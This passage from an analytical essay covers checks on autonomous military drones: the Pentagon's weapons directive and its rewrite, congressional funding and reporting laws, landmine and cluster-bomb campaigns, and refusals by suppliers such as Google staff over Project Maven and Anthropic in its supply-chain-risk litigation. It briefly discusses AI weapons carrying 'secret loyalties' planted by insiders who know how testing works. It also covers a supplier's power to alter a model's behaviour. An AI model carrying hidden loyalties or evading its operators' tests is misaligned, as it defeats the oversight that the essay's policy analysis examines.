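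The directive's main requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. The American government defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. This is a fair point about a missile defence system that has seconds to react, but it is much less persuasive for a drone that hunts people, for which the Pentagon could have set a minimum level and chose not to.

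A weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so the exemption depends on how the service intends to use it. The Altius can therefore remain classed as semi-autonomous because of its operators' instructions. Commanders need approval to switch to autonomous use, but only the instruction prevents them from switching without it. Just Security has argued that such definitions of semi-autonomy need updating.

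The directive also judges weapons by whether they obey their commanders. It counts an engagement as unintended when force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Those who give the orders must follow the laws of war, and lawyers must review each weapon, but no provision requires a weapon to refuse any order. Drones that hit only the protesters a president had chosen would therefore meet the standard for an intended engagement. The requirements for cybersecurity and tamper protection help against intruders, but less against the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors fear, because the insider who plants one may also know how the service will test for it.

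Outsiders cannot tell how strictly senior Pentagon officials review autonomous weapons. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had needed the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or the department had waived it. The publication also noted that later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. After the 2023 revision, the department would not clearly answer months of questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A review that has never rejected a weapon could be deterring bad proposals before they reach it or could be a formality.

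Software that recommends targets to people raises a different problem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs that combine sensor data and select targets should themselves count as weapon systems, because they increasingly decide what a drone or missile will hit. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war with Iran. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. People may have approved every strike, but at that pace they could have had little time to question the targets.

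### Ninety days to rewrite the rule

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. He also told the armed forces to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. The 2023 process is therefore best read as the baseline for judging whatever replaces it.

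The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders responsible for protecting Americans' constitutional rights. But a final clause states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so citizens cannot sue under it to make the Pentagon follow these safeguards.

The department's priorities already seemed to be changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the Pentagon's January AI strategy had apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less alarmed, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that Congress now had an opportunity to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

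Horowitz is probably right that soldiers don't want weapons that malfunction, so military self-interest should preserve much of the testing. Self-interest gives militaries less reason to keep the parts of the rule that protect other people from weapons that work as intended.

### What Congress controls

Congress can stop a weapon by refusing to pay for it. In 1985 it barred the Air Force from testing a new anti-satellite missile against objects in space, while the Soviet Union had paused its own tests. The Air Force gave up the programme three years later. Congress didn't need access to the missile's software or the consent of its commanders, which gives it a power that no defensive tool has.

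They have not tried to use it this way on drones. The senators who held back the administration's money objected mainly to the funding method, and their bill would still pay for more drones than before. Congress is also a weaker check when it cannot track the spending, as happened with Replicator, and citizens cannot easily ask their representatives to cut one of DAWG's classified weapons.

Congress has also used its annual defence acts to demand information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the act for 2026, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of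 granting any waiver and tell them why, for which weapon and for how long.

These laws make it harder to hide a change of policy, at least from the members of Congress who receive the reports. But the Pentagon can grant a waiver and explain it a month later, which is a long time in a war like the one with Iran.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of a stronger law, which would write the directive's review into statute so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. According to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require a way for people to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, records of how each weapon selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted text that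 came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so the idea has some support in both parties.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it sets no numerical or practical minimum for "appropriate" human judgement. It gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own directive. Even the Senate version would improve supervision of a fleet without reducing its size.

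Individual legislators have much less power than Congress as a whole. On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions about the rewrite and requested answers within two weeks. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent American troops' own weapons from attacking them, and whether DAWG had any staff devoted to reducing civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) put some pressure on Hegseth by making the letter public, but a senator in the minority cannot force a secretary to reply.

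The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a test of what happens when Congress does nothing. According to the planners' November memo, which Vincent obtained, the fallback if no law passes is for the secretary to delegate powers he already has. He could presumably give the project's staff control over existing drone offices and let them operate much like a command.

The fallback is limited because the secretary cannot appropriate money and the Senate has to confirm the four-star commander. But supporters can start the command without a majority in Congress, while opponents would need a majority to stop it, and probably a two-thirds majority if the president vetoed their bill.

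### Limits that rivals might accept

Congress could restrict only American autonomous weapons, and many members would hesitate to do that while China kept building its own. A treaty could restrict both countries. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first version of Directive 3000.09, told Rodriguez that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong, but he thinks more specific measures are possible.

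Scharre's main worry is speed. If one side lets machines respond in milliseconds, the other may feel forced to do the same, and a clash could escalate before anyone understands it. He compares this to a flash crash in a stock market, where trading programs react to one another until prices collapse. Exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, but no authority can pause a war in the same way, and Scharre admits he doesn't know how to impose a speed limit on it. He still expects the shift to fully machine-speed warfare to take decades, so governments have time to negotiate.

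The easiest limit to agree on is human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024. Neither country gave up much, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision.

A limit on targets would matter more for drone fleets. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and regulate those that attack objects. Such a rule would leave most of Admiral Paparo's plan for the Taiwan Strait intact, because his drones would mainly have to find ships, but it would prohibit the weapons a ruler would most want to use against a crowd. It therefore looks like the best compromise available, because the armed forces would give up relatively little and it would address the danger that worries Buterin most. Its weakness is that software can turn a drone that hunts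 ships into one that hunts people, so a treaty would need some way to verify compliance.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The forum works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

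In the same month, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

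The term "human control" can cover almost all of either government's weapons. Even a swarm that chooses its own targets could qualify, because a commander was involved in the decision by launching it. The statements are still useful because each government will find it harder to defend a weapon that plainly contradicts them, but so far neither has had to cancel anything.

### How campaigners changed what states stockpile

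The landmine campaign is the best evidence that people outside government can do more than this. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Several of them worked with civilians whom mines had maimed, often years after a war had ended, and they put them at the centre of the debate. They also challenged the military case for mines. A 1996 study for the Red Cross, which a group of officers endorsed, found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided the outcome of wars.

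That spring, governments negotiating in the same Geneva forum that now handles autonomous weapons agreed only on modest restrictions on landmines. The campaigners and a group of sympathetic governments then left the forum. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Negotiators could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could veto it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

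The treaty forbids members to use, make, transfer or keep antipersonnel mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, counts more than 55 million mines destroyed. That destruction changed what states physically own, which no tool in Buterin's four families has done.

The weapon also resembles an autonomous one, because a mine can go off when a person comes near or touches it, without anyone deciding to kill that particular person. The treaty bans mines that work this way but permits those that a soldier watches and sets off with a switch. Claymore mines can work either way, and members may keep them if they use only the switch. Like the operating procedures for the Altius, this rule relies on a promise about how soldiers will use a weapon that could do more. It suggests that such a promise can be part of a workable treaty.

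The largest military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia alone has held an estimated 26 million mines. The campaign against mines did influence the United States for a time. Landmine Monitor recorded only one American use between the Gulf War of 1991 and 2024, a single munition in Afghanistan. But in November 2024, President Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, whose army was struggling to slow Russian infantry.

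Members that felt threatened have since left too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. A member can leave the treaty with only six months' notice, unless it is at war when that period ends. Ukraine could not legally leave during the war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

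The treaty still limits mines despite these withdrawals. More than 150 states remain in it, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines that it would now have to replace. But the withdrawals show that the ban was strongest where governments saw little need for the weapon. Commanders regard drones as central to winning a war, and most of the countries with the largest fleets also refused to give up mines. Drone disarmament would also be easier to reverse, because a government that had removed autonomous targeting could put it back with a software update, whereas Finland cannot restore the mines it destroyed.

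A treaty among smaller states would stop its members from buying autonomous weapons that target people and shrink the export market for them. It might also embarrass the great powers into restraint, as the mine ban once did, but it would not itself remove any drones from the American or Chinese fleets.

### Restraints that depend on the people they restrain

A decentralist can reply that almost everything in this case depends on the government's willingness to be bound. The Pentagon writes the directive, and its deputy secretary can waive it. The president can order a new version in 90 days and nominates the officials who review the weapons. Governments can leave the treaties they negotiate. Someone planning to misuse a fleet would deal with these obstacles first, probably through lawful appointments and revisions. Buterin's programme exists largely because he does not want people's safety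 to depend on who holds central power.

The objection is strongest against rules that the armed forces write for themselves. It is weaker against Congress, because power in the American government is divided. Trump's party controlled both chambers, yet by mid-November Congress had not granted most of his request for drones. Legislators had won separate elections, and he could not dismiss them. This division of power works as a decentralized check, much like the Swiss cantons that Buterin admires, so Buterin has no reason to object to it merely because it is part of the state.

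China has no equivalent check. Its legislature has never rejected a government budget, and its armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Domestic law therefore restrains the American fleet far more than the Chinese one, though they are the two largest, and this gives American commanders an argument for loosening their own rules. Only an agreement between the two governments would remove that argument, and institutions are weakest at securing such agreements.

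Lawmakers have the most influence over autonomous weapons before the government buys them, because Congress takes months to act and a fleet of drones could seize a capital in a night. Lawmakers keep some influence afterwards because drones become outdated so quickly that a fleet needs new money every year to stay useful against a modern army. But an ageing fleet would still be dangerous to people who have no jammers, so a funding cut would protect a foreign enemy sooner than it protected the country's own citizens.

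## Whether suppliers, staff and investors can withhold what a military needs

A government needs engineers to design its drones, companies to build them and investors to finance the companies. Like Congress, any of them can act before a fleet exists, in their case by refusing to take part. Of the decentralist levers, meaning ways for people outside the central government to change what it builds, only refusal acts directly on the weapons at this stage. Batteries and secure phones help a city only once the drones are on their way.

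This is also the first point where the positions disagree about something that evidence can test. Decentralists can hope that a government that needs the consent of many private parties will have to bargain for it. People who rely on law expect the government to find a more willing supplier or punish the one that refused. Commanders think that no supplier should have a veto in wartime.

### Five suppliers and one buyer

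The effect of a refusal depends on substitutability, which is how easily a buyer can replace a supplier that refuses to sell. As an invented example, suppose five companies could each write the software for a drone swarm, and the military needs only one of them. It goes without only if all five refuse. If each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that they all refuse is:

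0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If each refuses with probability 0.5, it is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

So the military has a 41 per cent chance of finding a seller even when every company is very reluctant. To keep that chance at or below 50 per cent, each company would have to refuse with a probability of at least 0.87. Independence between companies helps the military because it needs only one willing seller, just as independence between the ten zones in the earlier example helped the country because it needed only one zone to hold.

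Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are linked. If the threat of punishment lowered each company's probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance that all five would refuse would fall from 59 to 3 per cent. A shared rule can make a complete refusal more likely. If all five followed one industry rule that had an even chance of forbidding the work, there would be a 50 per cent chance that they all refused. The landmine treaty bound manufacturers in its member states to a shared rule in roughly this way.

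The example leaves out time and quality. A replacement may cost more, arrive later or work less well, so a refusal that doesn't stop a weapon could still delay it. But the military doesn't need any supplier's consent if it can download a capable, openly released model.

### Physicists against the missile shield

In the mid-1980s thousands of American scientists pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society (APS). The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was Ronald Reagan's programme to build a shield against long-range missiles. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

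The SDI office did not need most of these people. Its special assistant, Lieutenant Colonel Pete Worden, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic, and he believed that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. Staff at industrial and national laboratories circulated a milder letter, which asked Congress to limit the programme but did not commit them to refusing its money. They had little control over who funded their work, so for some, pledging to refuse SDI money might have meant promising to resign.

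The government could also put pressure on critics. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told senators he was not particularly interested in funding even basic research by people who openly rejected the department's aims. Meanwhile, the Pentagon paid for a growing share of American physics research.

The United States never deployed the shield Reagan described. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, credited expert studies of its technical limits and Congress's declining confidence in it. There is little sign that the programme ran short of scientists. But the signatories also said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress, and a professor who gives up research money is more credible than one who only signs a petition. The boycott may well have helped persuade them, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the studies.

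This kind of persuasion worked against a weapon that many experts thought would fail. Physics Today describes a poll of 549 physicists in which 83 per cent agreed that the Russians could develop effective countermeasures. Engineers who refuse to work on attack drones cannot argue to Congress that the drones will fail, because they plainly work.

### Textron stops making cluster bombs

Investors tried to stop an existing weapon, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a cluster munition made by the American aerospace company Textron. Cluster munitions scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and can kill civilians years later. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's warheads used sensors to find vehicles below them, and in that respect it was a forerunner of today's autonomous weapons.

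On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions. It was the last company producing them in the United States, according to *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016). Campaigners had spent years urging banks and funds to drop the company, and Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* presents the decision as a great success for them. But the campaign's research had found that 49 financial institutions still had ties to Textron that year, worth about $12.4 billion, so the company had not run out of investors when it decided to stop.

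Textron stopped making cluster bombs after running short of customers. In its filing with the financial regulator, the company cited reduced orders and the difficulty of getting official approval for sales in the "current political environment". Its spokesman also gave falling orders as the reason, according to AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). The American government had not budgeted for new purchases since 2007, and in May 2016 it suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia after evidence that cluster munitions had harmed civilians in Yemen. Campaigners probably helped to create that political environment and so contributed to the lost sales, but they would have had much less success against a weapon that the Pentagon was eager to buy.

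American forces kept the cluster bombs they already owned after production ended. Orbital ATK, which had made a key component for Textron, also held a contract to test how long the stockpile would last. Northrop Grumman took over the testing when it bought Orbital ATK, and announced in January 2021 that it would stop the testing. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* (2021) described this as a sign that the stigma against the weapon was spreading, even in a country outside the 2008 treaty that bans it. In 2023, President Biden sent Ukraine cluster shells from American stocks.

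For drones, investors have even less influence. A fund that sells its shares in a drone maker sells them to somebody else, who may care less about how the drones are used. The company loses money only if so many investors stay away that raising capital becomes expensive, and a government can make up for that with large orders.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

Staff can withhold their labour, which is harder to replace than money. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help drone operators identify what their cameras had filmed. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and several resigned.

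They won on 1 June, when Google's executives told staff that the company would not renew the contract but would keep working on it until March 2019 (The Intercept, 2018). Google then published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Other large technology companies had wanted the work from the start, according to The Intercept (2019). In December 2019, nine months after Google's work was due to end, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) relayed a report that Palantir had taken on the work. Any gap may have been much shorter than nine months, since Palantir could have started well before the news came out.

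Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. The company removed it from its public website in February 2025, and in spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000, a quarter of the number who signed in 2018. This time the executives kept the contract and told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the armed forces.

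*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons for the change. Layoffs have made technology workers easier to intimidate and harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven and is not the article's author, says the company afterwards closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to coordinate. Many staff did not know about the new contract because Google had never clearly announced it.

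Google could also point out that its competitors had already signed. A protest is therefore weaker when other companies can do the work, even before the military has to replace anyone. An engineer risks her job by refusing, and she has less reason to take that risk if she expects a rival to do the same work next month.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test because the military was already using the company's product. The Defense Department began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, according to an April 2026 order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Anthropic was also the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

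Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still prohibited the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts would have removed both prohibitions. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new language.

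Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help the department improve it. He objected to surveillance because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow such surveillance.

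Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to label it a supply-chain risk. He said it had also threatened to force the company to drop the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He found the last two threats contradictory because the department would be treating the company as a danger and Claude as essential.

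The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, insisted that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the military would pursue them.

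The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations, because commanders cannot plan around software that may not work for a mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

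Decentralists should take this worry seriously too. A company that could disable an army's software during a war would have a great deal of unelected power, and so would anyone who took control of the company. Refusing openly before delivery avoids that problem, because the buyer knows what it is getting.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

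Anthropic refused two future uses of its models but kept supplying them for current ones. Amodei promised in *A statement from Dario Amodei* to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. He did not want soldiers to lose important tools during major combat operations. American forces had already used Claude in the war with Iran.

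The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

- The narrower law, section 3252 of the military code, went to a federal district court in California. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures temporarily on 26 March.
- The broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case.

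The judges explained the April decision by weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. The quotation appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's record of its reasons slim in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling changed little in practice, and a week later Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's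 *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit then upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the opinion. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the government, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one for ever.

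Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had been concerned with deception and sabotage, and that the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

To justify its caution, the government had also told Lin's court that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That difficulty is a reason to worry about a supplier's hidden influence, and an equally good reason to accept Amodei's claim that nobody should yet trust such a model to choose targets.

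On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

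If the September ruling survives, refusing will cost a company more than the contract it turns down. Lawyers have advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with many such customers could lose far more business from them than from the Pentagon. A government can therefore lower suppliers' probability of refusing from 0.9 towards 0.5 without changing anyone's opinion of autonomous weapons.

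### The suppliers that accepted

The Pentagon had more than enough alternatives to Anthropic. Nolan reported that by early May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms that allow any lawful use on classified systems, and that only Anthropic had refused. Some of these companies mainly provide chips or computing services, so they are not all direct substitutes for Claude, but at least three make competing models.

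OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before it signed its contract. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, thought the contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he added that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

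Google's terms are looser. Its contract includes language that the military should not use its AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the contract does not oblige the Pentagon to comply. Google also has to adjust any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the deal shameful.

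The refusal may therefore have changed some of the wording that a rival obtained, at least on surveillance. There is less evidence that it affected weapons. A Google researcher told Nolan that large language models are still too slow and too big to run inside a drone, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop any drones from flying. Such models matter more in the software that helps commanders find targets and plan attacks, and several suppliers are now available for that work.

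Using several suppliers also gives a military some protection against capture by a bad one, as Finnveden argued. But a decentralist who asks the Pentagon to buy from many companies makes a conscientious refusal by any one of them less effective.

### The robot makers' pledge

Companies can try to refuse together, as the five suppliers in the invented example would have to. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints the text.

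The signatories' main concern was people who had filmed themselves strapping guns to commercial robots. The companies said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. So from the start the pledge placed few limits on state fleets, although the companies had promised not to support arming their own robots, even for a government.

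Soldiers armed Unitree's robots anyway. In November 2023 US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher, according to Kharon, a firm that investigates corporate links to security risks. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) reports that Chinese troops brought armed Unitree B1 robot dogs to Cambodia in May 2024. In July 2025 a college in Chongqing held a military exercise with two more of the company's robots, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher.

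Unitree says that it has always been a civilian company and that third parties made the modifications. Sun thinks this is broadly true. The company's Go2 robot dog costs about $1,600, so a soldier, a student or an intermediary can buy one and bolt a weapon to it. A manufacturer that sells to the public can refuse a direct military order but cannot easily control what happens to its robots after the sale.

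### What a Chinese company can refuse

Universities are one likely route from Unitree to the Chinese military, though nobody has shown how the army obtained the robots in its videos. Nearly 30 universities bought Unitree products over about five years, and Kharon found that at least eight of them held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One buyer, North University of China, stated in its purchasing documents that it wanted a Unitree robot for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree meant to keep its pledge, it had good reason to question that order.

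Sun argues that the Chinese system doesn't need a company's consent. Officials designate promising firms for tax breaks, cheap finance and access to public buyers. No one had to order the robot maker Unitree to make a weapon. It reported 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in tax incentives for the first nine months of 2025. That November a ministry appointed its founder, Wang Xingxing, vice-chair of a committee on standards for humanoid robots, alongside a research institute from a major defence group.

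This argument from incentives doesn't show that Unitree ever wanted to refuse and failed. The company might have valued its subsidies and been content not to ask where its robots went. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the case, because rules introduced in March 2025 restrict what people in China can publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew details of the army's use of its robots, it could not disclose them without breaking the law.

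For years, regulatory burdens, worries about secrecy and the risk of foreign sanctions discouraged private Chinese technology companies from working with the military, according to Tai Ming Cheung, a professor at the University of California San Diego. This was a quiet, commercial kind of refusal, and foreign governments gave companies part of the reason for it. That reason weakens once a company is blacklisted, because it then has less to lose by accepting military work. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese companies that it says support the military, which now has 188 names (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*).

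Staff at Chinese companies have fewer options than staff at Google. An engineer can resign, as Wang Xingxing did from the drone maker DJI. Organising a public letter would be much more dangerous, and the secrecy rules could make it hard for employees even to confirm that their product had reached the army.

A Reuters review by Baptista of over 100 procurement notices, patents and other records found Chinese military institutions testing humanoid robots and trying to buy them. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) documents robot dogs, including armed ones, across the main Chinese ground formations facing India. Commanders in Washington can therefore object that refusal by suppliers, staff or investors restrains only a government that tolerates it. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one court, but no Chinese supplier has a comparable way to resist the Communist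 Party's army.

### Measuring the delay

No one has shown that any of these refusals delayed or altered an autonomous weapon that later reached troops. One well-documented case would help greatly to settle the disagreement. It would need the date the military planned to field the weapon, the date it actually did, and records that attribute the difference to a supplier or its staff. Without such records, it would be easy to mistake an ordinary technical problem for a successful boycott, since programmes like Replicator miss deadlines even without protests.

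The existing cases suggest how long the delay might be. Any gap in Google's part of Maven lasted at most nine months, the time between Google's planned departure and the report about Palantir, and was probably shorter. The Pentagon's order allowed 180 days for removing Claude, a period that ended on 2 September 2026. If a targeting or command system that depended on Claude became available much later than planned, the delay should appear in the department's records, although many of them will be secret.

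Six months is a meaningful delay for drones, because it is the interval between Drone Dominance contests. It might also give Congress time to finish a law like the one the Senate committee drafted in June. But the delay helps only if somebody uses the time, and the suppliers who refuse cannot make legislators act.

Refusal would be much more powerful where few people can do the work, as might be the case for the swarm software that Replicator never obtained. If only two or three teams in the country could write it, and each refused with probability 0.9, the military would fail to get it 81 per cent of the time with two teams and 73 per cent with three. Those teams could also set conditions, such as requiring approval from more than one institution for any mission over an American city. They would have this leverage until another team learned to write the software.

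## Whether open and verifiable technology restrains a fleet or feeds it

Engineers who can write swarm software for a government lose their leverage if somebody publishes equally good software for free. Buterin's programme still favours open tools, because people can check how they work and no single company controls them.

Decentralists and sceptics disagree again here, on a question that evidence could answer. Decentralists hope that technology anyone can inspect will make armed forces easier to hold to account. Sceptics expect armies to adopt the useful parts and refuse inspection.

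### A hobby autopilot over Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases, one in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, agents had smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly knew nothing of the plan, parked the trucks near the bases. The Ukrainians then opened the cabin roofs remotely and launched 117 drones.

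The pilots were outside Russia and flew the drones through Russia's own mobile phone networks. Commands sent that way can arrive late, and a small drone may crash before a correction reaches it. The Ukrainians therefore used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program whose code anyone can download and change. It worked with a cheap onboard computer, a webcam and a modem to keep each drone level and on course between commands.

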